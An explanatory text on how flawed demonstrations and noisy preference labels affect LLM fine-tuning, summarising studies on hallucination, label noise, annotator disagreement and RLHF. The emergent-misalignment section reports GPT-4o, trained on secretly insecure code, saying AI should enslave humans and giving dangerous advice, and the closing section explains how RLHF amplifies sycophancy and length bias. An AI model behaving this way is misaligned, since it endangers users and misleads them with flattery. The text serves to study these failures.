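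In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

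People often have the same misconceptions about subjects they don't know well. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do better than each of them if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 50% in the other's, or 70% overall. If they each answer half the questions in both fields, their combined data is also 70% right. If each instead answers 80% of the questions in their own field and 20% in the other's, the data is 82% right. A model that matches this data does better than either person, even without a lower sampling temperature.

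On the internet, people naturally write more about subjects they know, so lawyers comment on law more than doctors do. An annotation company that assigns prompts at random loses this advantage. It can recover some of it by letting annotators skip questions outside their expertise, although some questions may then go unanswered.

### True answers that the model doesn't know

An accurate demonstration can still make a model less truthful. Suppose the prompt asks where a place called Benedict is, and the annotator correctly answers "Hubbard County". If the model didn't learn this in pretraining, it has no basis for that answer. Training can make it memorise the fact, but many researchers suspected that such examples also teach a general habit of giving plausible answers without having learned the correct ones.

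To test this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first had to find out what a model knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as who founded an organisation. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different solved examples and collected 17 answers to each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if the model's most likely answer was right with all ten prompts. They split the facts in between into two further groups. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

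The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. When they stopped training there, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and those facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised everything. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of test questions about other, highly known facts at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after full training.

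Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula for accuracy on the test questions, in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns them all, the formula predicts accuracy to fall by about 4 points. In the experiment with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after full training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions the training data didn't contain.

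One remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%, but the share it answered wrongly fell from 57% to 22%. Longer training also stopped reducing the accuracy of the answers it gave. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

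PaLM 2-S was the only model in the study, but newer models show the same problem. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. As the models learned new facts, their accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained only known facts.

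Kaplan and colleagues doubt that learning new facts makes a model less accurate mainly by teaching it to guess. They taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. If guessing were the main cause, the codes should have reduced accuracy as much as the names did. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there.

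A further test with 10,000 facts supports this. Mixing parts of codes into the names produced four groups, which differed in how closely the model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points in the group with the least resemblance, and by 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points in the other groups as resemblance increased.

The experiment measured forgetting and provides strong evidence about it, but weaker evidence about whether a model will invent an answer to a question it could never answer. A model might also learn to guess only when a name looks like a code, and the test on real cities would not detect this.

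Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that how unknown facts are distributed matters as well as how many there are. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth, and taught the models some of these facts before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new to the model, the model's accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the data also included some known facts about the attribute, and adding a few known facts near the end of training reversed much of it. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the key results on Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and a larger Qwen 2.5.

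Demonstrations for a chatbot are usually longer than these one-line answers and mix facts with explanation. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore used 3,468 volunteer-written demonstrations from OpenAssistant. Another model broke each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual one. The researchers counted a claim as known if the pretrained model's answers to at least two of the questions supported it and no more than two contradicted it. For Qwen 3 4B, 79% of the factual claims counted as known. The researchers then removed the unknown claims, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

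The table compares Qwen 3 4B fine-tuned on the original answers with the same model fine-tuned on the rewritten ones. The models answered questions about 500 varied people, places and things in one test and wrote biographies of 500 people in the other. An automatic checker compared each claim with web pages or Wikipedia.

| Test | Training answers | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
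|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied topics | Original | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |
| Varied topics | Rewritten | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 |
| Biographies | Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

The second model made fewer false claims, but it also made fewer correct ones and refused to write half of the biographies. OLMo 3 7B showed a similar pattern. Replacing human answers with the pretrained model's own answers gave no clear improvement, since a model can also make things up before fine-tuning.

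Whether a demonstration is good depends partly on the model that learns from it. An annotator who adds an obscure but correct detail may improve the training data for a large model but worsen it for a small one. Developers can limit the damage without rewriting their data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak. When they penalised changes to the model's output probabilities, the drop was 1.7 points, and the model's answers scored no worse on a standard test.

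### Copying a stronger model's manner

The same problem arises when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, because the larger model has learned more facts. ChatGPT's answers also all have a confident tone and a clear structure, so a small model trained on them gets thousands of examples of that style but perhaps only one of any particular fact.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the pretrained models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. Starting from a larger pretrained model helped more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

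A comparison by Becker and colleagues suggests that style still transfers more easily than knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the Tülu 3 instruction data, most of it written by models. The model followed precise formatting instructions 71.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% after training on the much smaller OpenAssistant dataset. But only 34.4% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported, slightly fewer than the 36.0% with OpenAssistant. The two datasets differ in many ways, so this is only a rough check.

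Imitation can teach a model real skill when the answers include the steps that lead to the result. In 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and the models became much better at mathematics. The 2023 result therefore holds best for general chat data and for knowledge the smaller model lacks.

### Bad answers in one subject

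Most mistakes in demonstrations affect answers to similar questions, but some can also change how a model answers unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

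In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not misbehave on unrelated questions, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause the misbehavior. The first model seems to have misbehaved because its demonstrations showed someone secretly giving a user harmful code.

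Training on bad answers favours any change to the model that makes those answers more likely. Pretraining text contains many malicious or careless characters, so a model can fit the data by behaving more like one of them in general. OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on bad answers strengthened a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associated with a "toxic persona", and artificially weakening that pattern reduced the misbehaviour. The effect appeared with bad code and with wrong advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance.

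OpenAI also mixed good and bad answers and found that broad misbehaviour appeared when between 25% and 75% of the answers were bad, depending on the subject. Ordinary human error rarely makes up so much of a dataset, and these answers were wrong on purpose, so honest but imperfect annotators are unlikely to cause the effect, though a narrow dataset from a malicious or badly supervised vendor could. The damage was also fairly easy to reverse with a few hundred good examples.

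Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

### Annotators who follow different rules

Two answers can each be acceptable and still make poor training data together. For example, one annotator may admit when a fact is uncertain, while another always gives a best guess. A model trained on both learns to do either for the same kind of question. It will switch between them at random when sampled at a temperature of 1. At a low temperature, it will choose whichever is slightly more likely given the exact wording of the prompt, so a user who rephrases a question may get an admission of uncertainty instead of a guess.

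An experiment by Becker and colleagues shows how much such contradictions can matter, although they designed it to test unknown facts. They trained Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the OpenAssistant data. Each had the same prompts, with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and only the factual claims in the answers differed. All of these claims were known to the model in the first version, half in the second and none in the third.

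After training on the first version, the model refused 214 of the 500 requests for biographies. It refused 13 after the second and only 4 after the third, even though all three versions contained the same number of refusals. The first version consistently showed the model stating what it knew and otherwise refusing. The other two mixed refusals with answers full of claims that the model didn't know, and it learned to answer almost everything. The share of supported claims in the biographies was 51.8% with the first version and about 39% with both others, so removing half of the contradiction barely helped. The experiment used a single model and dataset, and the answers in the third version also contained fewer claims.

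Consistent data can also teach a model to apply a rule too broadly. Becker and colleagues' main model, trained on the rewritten answers, refused 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing that required no facts it lacked. In another test, half of the questions were unanswerable because they asked about invented things. The model refused 79% of these, compared with 51% for the model trained on the original demonstrations, but the share of refusals that were justified fell from 68% to 63%.

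### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

After instruction tuning, developers usually try to correct a model's bad habits by training it on preference comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, asked whether this still works when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to a reward model and PPO. DPO adjusts the model directly to make the preferred answer in each comparison more probable relative to the other. Like PPO, it penalises moving too far from the starting model.

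Their own method, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate model on each half.
3. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half.
4. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace demonstrations where the annotator preferred the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.

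A fresh copy of the pretrained model then learns from the corrected dataset. The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it has memorised for prompts it was trained on. On new prompts, models in these experiments were more accurate than the demonstrations they had learned from. Ye and colleagues say the mistakes were systematic rather than random, so averaging out scattered errors probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The models were also larger than the ones that wrote the demonstrations and could draw on what they had learned in pretraining.

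To simulate unreliable annotators, Ye and colleagues mostly used small models. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The Mistral model's accuracy on school mathematics developed as follows:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
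| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement also beat DPO in three other settings: mathematics with a larger model, database queries, and a mix of ordinary and unsafe instructions. DPO improved the mathematics model when a perfect judge made the comparisons. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a strong penalty to avoid overoptimisation, and that penalty also stopped it from correcting what the model had learned from bad demonstrations. DPO variants designed to tolerate wrong preference labels did little better. Refinement avoids this problem because each new model starts from the pretrained one and never learns the mistakes that the annotator has already replaced.

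The comparisons were still essential. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking the annotator, the models got worse.

The researchers also tested the method with people, limiting their time to make them less reliable. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and at most a minute for each comparison. One worker who was asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. A worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

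The gains were modest, and Ye and colleagues did not compare refinement with RLHF that uses a separate reward model. Refinement also depends on annotators recognising a better answer. Someone who wrote a bad answer in a hurry could plausibly do this, but someone who believes the bad answer is much less likely to. For example, an annotator who thinks the coat still costs $100 would reject the correction to $99.

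## Mistakes and disagreement in preference judgements

Comparisons can repair poor demonstrations only if annotators usually pick the better answer. Annotators sometimes misread an answer, lose concentration or click the wrong button. Researchers call these random mistakes label noise. Two annotators can also choose differently without either making a mistake, because they want different things from an answer. In both cases, the developer sees one vote for A and one for B. Collecting more votes will average out the random mistakes but won't remove differences in what annotators want.

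### What random slips cost

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, and each annotator records the opposite of their real preference with probability $\varepsilon$. The votes for A come from people who prefer A and record it correctly, plus people who prefer B and slip:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

If 80% of annotators prefer A and a quarter of all votes go the wrong way, A gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25, or 65% of the votes. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows that the lead always shrinks by the same factor:

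$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the more popular answer stays ahead and will win with enough votes, but slips raise the number needed. If annotators had no preference at all, A's share of $n$ votes would still vary around one half by chance, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A's expected lead is twice this standard deviation when $n$ is 1 divided by the square of the lead. A lead of 0.30 takes about 11 votes, and a lead of 0.15 takes about 44, four times as many. The number of votes needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

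| Votes reversed | A's share of votes if 80% prefer it | Comparisons needed, relative to no slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 65% | 4 |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 100 |

These multipliers apply to finding out which answer is more popular. Estimating how popular it is requires a somewhat larger multiplier, about 5.7 in the example, because a 65% share also varies more by chance than an 80% share.

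A reward model learns from similar comparisons across a whole dataset, so no single pair needs 44 votes. Very roughly, 100,000 comparisons with a quarter of the votes reversed by mistake are as useful as 25,000 without mistakes.

Mistaken votes also shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. If a quarter of the votes are reversed, an 80% preference appears as 65%, which reduces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model from 1.39 to 0.62. The reduction is greater when nearly everyone agrees. A 99% preference appears as 74.5%, and the difference falls from 4.60 to 1.07. A reward model trained on noisy votes may therefore rank a terrible answer below a mediocre one but still penalise it too little.

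### How often annotators agree

Developers rarely know $\varepsilon$, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. If both prefer the same answer and make mistakes independently, they agree when both choose that answer or both make a mistake, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's annotators would then mean that each made a mistake about 16% of the time.

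Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the dataset, reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. If both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong just under 25% of the time. If the researchers made no mistakes, the crowd workers were wrong about 37% of the time.

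*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiles noise rates from earlier work, including 19% to 37% for human judgements on MT-Bench. These appear to be rates of disagreement between two judges, which overstate how often each judge errs. For example, two judges who each err independently in a little under 11% of cases will disagree in 19%.

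None of these calculations shows that an annotator made a mistake. Suppose every annotator records their preference perfectly, but on each pair 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will again agree 73% of the time. Distinguishing mistakes from real differences in preference requires looking at the comparisons themselves.

### Auditing HH-RLHF

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, rechecked 160 comparisons from HH-RLHF, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. Three members of their lab judged whether the originally chosen answer was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. The majority decided each comparison.

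The majority preferred the rejected answer in 25% of comparisons and called both answers bad in another 25%, so it backed the original choice in at most half. When it found one answer better, it disagreed with the original annotator at least a third of the time. With only 160 comparisons, the true value of each 25% figure could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%.

The new judges didn't agree especially well either. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They were also researchers who knew the dataset well, so their majority reflects the taste of one lab and can't simply be treated as the truth.

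Some of the original choices were plain mistakes. One user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other suggestions. The annotator chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. In another conversation, a user asked whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night. Both answers helped with the burglary, but the original annotator had to pick one because the form had no option for rejecting both.

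Yeh and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind the comparisons on which their own judges disagreed, and behind those where both answers were bad:

| Reason | Judges disagreed | Both answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake in the original label | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, or too little context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
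| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 4% | 36% |

Differences in taste, criteria and thresholds account for 94% of the judges' disagreements. For example, a user asked for a program that reads e-books aloud. One answer was a question about the user's budget and file format, while the other went straight to a list of programs. An annotator will prefer the question if they value precision and the list if they value speed.

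The breakdown leaves out the comparisons where the majority clearly preferred the rejected answer. Most plain mistakes would be among those comparisons, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many labels in HH-RLHF are mistakes.

### Estimating noise without people

A software tool can screen a whole dataset much faster than people can. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the tool Cleanlab on five public datasets and reported the share of examples it flagged as noise:

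| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab trains a classifier on part of a dataset and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so the classifier never predicts a label it was trained on. Cleanlab then flags examples where the classifier confidently predicts a different label from the one given. Suppose the classifier gives answers labelled "good" an average probability of 0.70 of being good. If it gives an answer labelled "bad" a probability of 0.85 of being good, Cleanlab flags that answer as probably mislabelled. No person checks the flags, so a flagged label may still be correct.

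This method has a particular problem when applied to HH-RLHF. The training set contains about 161,000 comparisons, but the table counts almost exactly twice as many examples, so Pan and colleagues seem to have treated each answer as a separate example, labelled "chosen" or "rejected". But whether an annotator chose an answer depends on the other answer in the pair. The burglary advice that won its comparison is a bad answer, so a good classifier would predict the label "rejected" and Cleanlab would flag it, even though the annotator may have picked the less harmful of the two.

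HelpSteer's annotators instead rate the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. A rating describes the answer itself, so it is easier to predict from the text. This probably explains part of the gap between 39% and 3.6%, and the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's annotators made eleven times as many mistakes. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and its 48% is close to the 50% of labels that a classifier would contradict by guessing.

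The method can also miss mistakes. When most annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the classifier learns it too and may flag the few annotators who don't.

The audit and the software both indicate that individual labels in HH-RLHF are unreliable, but neither can be used to determine how many are wrong.

### Adding noise on purpose

To measure how much noise harms a model, researchers need a dataset where they know the correct preference in every comparison. Gao and his co-authors made one using a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters, which they trained on real human preferences. They generated eight answers to each prompt with a much smaller model, T5-Large (770 million parameters), grouped the answers into four pairs, and treated the gold model's scores as the truth about which answer in each pair was better. They then reversed a chosen share of these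 preferences, trained the small model on the resulting data with DPO, and used the gold model to compare the small model's answers from before and after training.

Up to a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the share of comparisons the new model won by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The multipliers in the table above follow a similar pattern, rising slowly at first and then steeply. Training still helped a little at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels contained no information, it made the model slightly worse.

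Gao and colleagues compared purely random errors in preference judgements with two more realistic patterns, in which errors are more common when two answers are close in quality. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar damage. Removing pairs with similar scores improved the results when the errors were concentrated in those pairs, even though the best setting discarded more than half the data. It didn't help with purely random errors, which affect obvious pairs as often as close ones. Stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help.

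Real annotators probably make more errors on close pairs, so filtering should help in practice, though perhaps by less than in this experiment. The researchers identified close pairs using the gold model's scores, which a developer would not have.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report much milder effects. They used HelpSteer2, where annotators mark not only which answer is better but by how much, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Then they tested how often it scored the better answer higher on two standard benchmarks:

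| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The difference arises mainly because a label replaced at random often still favours the same response. A random draw from seven levels has a 3 in 7 chance of pointing the same way as the original label, a 3 in 7 chance of pointing the opposite way and a 1 in 7 chance of being a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of the preferences and turns another 4% into ties. This weakens the signal about as much as reversing one label in eight, which requires 1.8 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times required when 25% are reversed. The row with 50% of the labels replaced is the right comparison for reversing 25%, and it shows RewardBench accuracy falling by almost 9 points.

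The two experiments also measured different things. Gao and colleagues trained a model on the noisy preferences and judged its answers, while Afsharrad and colleagues only tested how well a reward model ranked existing answers. Many benchmark pairs have an obvious winner, which a reward model can find even if its scores are badly compressed. Reinforcement learning relies on smaller differences and pushes the model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model also started from a newer language model that was ten times the size of T5-Large and had already been instruction-tuned.

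Accuracy held up at 25% on RM-Bench but fell by 4 points on RewardBench. Both results are uncertain because the scores vary a lot between runs. In a related test that moved labels up or down by one level, RewardBench accuracy was higher with all labels moved (84.6%) than with 75% moved (80.8%).

The paper concludes from this related test that its method tolerates systematic errors in how strongly annotators express a preference. A simpler explanation is that the reward model never learned from a reversed preference, because moving a label by one level turns "slightly better" into either "better" or a tie.

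### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows how often annotators slip, it can build this into the training loss. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do so for labels that call a single answer good (1) or bad (0). Let $\mu$ be the probability that an annotator marks a good answer as bad, and $\nu$ the probability of marking a bad answer as good. If $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are the ordinary losses for the two labels, the corrected losses are

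$$\tilde{\ell}(1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1) - \mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}(0) = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell(0) - \nu\,\ell(1)}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

The correction gives the loss for each recorded label more weight than usual and subtracts a weighted loss for the opposite label. It also works for comparisons, where mistakes are equally likely in both directions, so $\mu$ and $\nu$ both equal $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded choice minus 0.5 times the loss for the other choice.

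In the moon-landing example, a vote for answer A had a loss of 0.31 and a vote for answer B a loss of 1.31. After the correction, the losses are −0.19 and 1.81. If an annotator prefers A but votes for B by mistake a quarter of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, the same as the original loss without mistakes. But the correction doesn't recover the lost information. Individual losses vary more than before, and the developer still needs several times as many comparisons as without mistakes.

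The method also depends on strong assumptions. Annotators must do better than chance, in the sense that $\mu+\nu<1$, and each answer must have one true label. Most importantly, the developer must know the noise rates, which differ from one example to the next. Almost everyone will notice that an assistant has booked a meeting for 2 PM instead of 10 AM, but people will often disagree about whether practical advice or sympathy is the better reply to someone in distress.

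Noisy votes alone aren't enough to work out these rates. If 65% of votes favour A, perhaps 80% of people prefer A and a quarter of the votes are slips. But everyone might prefer A with 35% of votes being slips, or 65% of people might prefer A with no slips. Pan and colleagues therefore use a small set of carefully checked labels. They train a second model to estimate noise rates that make the corrected labels match the checked labels on answers with similar content. This shifts some of the dependence on good human judgement from the large dataset to the small one.

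A wrong estimate of the rate of slips can make the reward model overconfident. Suppose everyone prefers A, the real rate is 10%, and the developer assumes 25%. A gets 90% of the votes, but under the developer's assumption, even a unanimous preference would give it only 75%. The average corrected loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so nothing in the loss limits the reward model's confidence.

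Other methods drop suspicious labels rather than reweighting them. The method in the optimal-transport paper behind the Cleanlab table removes a fixed share of labels, choosing those that fit worst with the labels on similar answers. In tests with artificially reversed labels, this lowered the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers. Language models trained with the reward model often improved less. The safety score of a Qwen 2.5 model rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

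Yeh and her co-authors recommend checking labels with a committee of reward models and removing the labels on which the committee disagrees with the annotator. In earlier work by the same group, models trained on data cleaned this way did significantly better than models trained on the original data.

### When nobody has made a mistake

All these corrections assume that an unusual vote is probably wrong. If 65% of annotators prefer A and 35% sincerely prefer B, a correction for 25% noise will train the reward model as if 80% preferred A. Filtering by similarity has the same weakness, because a minority with consistent tastes will disagree with the majority on many similar answers, and its votes will look like errors.

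One way to tell mistakes from disagreement is to ask the same people again. If everyone prefers A but votes for B by mistake 35% of the time, an annotator's two votes on the same pair will match only about 55% of the time. If instead 65% prefer A and 35% prefer B, almost everyone will vote the same way twice. Most preference datasets contain only one vote on each pair, so they can't be used for this test.

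Even perfectly recorded preferences can produce a surprising reward model. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each pair appears equally often in the data:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% prefer A |
| A against C | 60% prefer A |
| B against C | 100% prefer B |

Answer A is most people's first choice, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other two answers. But B wins 70% of its comparisons on average (40% against A and 100% against C), while A wins 60% and C wins 20%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results gives B a score 0.31 above A's and C a score 1.24 below A's. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

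Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't record, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives on average. They call these differences hidden context, which can be an annotator's values, circumstances or instructions. In HH-RLHF, for example, annotators looked for helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other. If a developer pools the two parts without labelling them, the reward model trains on data in which annotators preferred some answers that they would have rejected under the other instruction.

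A committee looking for a compromise might well pick B, because it is everybody's first or second choice, while 40% of people rank A last. But the developer probably never decided to use the rule that makes B win. The result also depends on which answers happen to be in the dataset. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would win with 60% of the votes. So a weak answer that the model generates during data collection can change which of two better answers the finished model learns to give.

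Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer. In their experiments on HH-RLHF, these ranges revealed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Favouring answers whose scores were acceptable even at the low end of the range made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. Developers can use the method to find where preferences conflict, but they still have to decide which preference to favour.

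### Whose preferences the model learns

When a reward model is trained on pooled judgements from many people, its scores depend on who those people were. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, lets researchers study this by linking each judgement to a profile of the person who made it. It covers about 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and rated the answers.

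The participants' backgrounds also influenced what they talked about. Yeh and her co-authors note that in PRISM, women and non-binary people brought up LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did. If a developer hires annotators from a narrow group and lets them write the prompts, the data will lack other people's questions as well as their opinions about the answers, and reweighting the votes afterwards can't add the missing questions.

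A broader group of annotators may still be unable to express its preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 15,000 people from representative samples in five countries. Their preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading language models. When a model writes several answers to the same prompt, they tend to express similar values, so people with different values cannot show that difference by choosing among them. In the earlier example, if the model never writes answer A, the data will contain no sign that most people would have preferred it.

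The researchers found that prompting a model to make its answers differ from one another helped training methods learn more varied preferences. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries. Such a dataset gives developers better information about how preferences differ, but a single reward model trained on it would still average them. To serve both the 60% and the 40%, the reward model or the finished model also needs information about which user the answer is for.

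## Biases that annotators share

A shared bias is an error that most annotators make in the same direction, such as choosing the longer of two equally good answers. Random slips and differences in taste, by contrast, pull a reward model in several directions. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the longer answer. After 100 votes, its share will usually be within 10 percentage points of 60%, and after 10,000 votes, within 1 point. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of the bias more precise, but it doesn't move the share toward the 50% that equally good answers should get.

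A reward model fitted to these votes scores the longer answer 0.41 higher, exactly as if it were better. Reinforcement learning then enlarges the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this using the policy that RLHF would produce if training found the best possible solution to its objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

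Here $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The formula multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by nearly 60. A model that at first wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the longer one 98% of the time.

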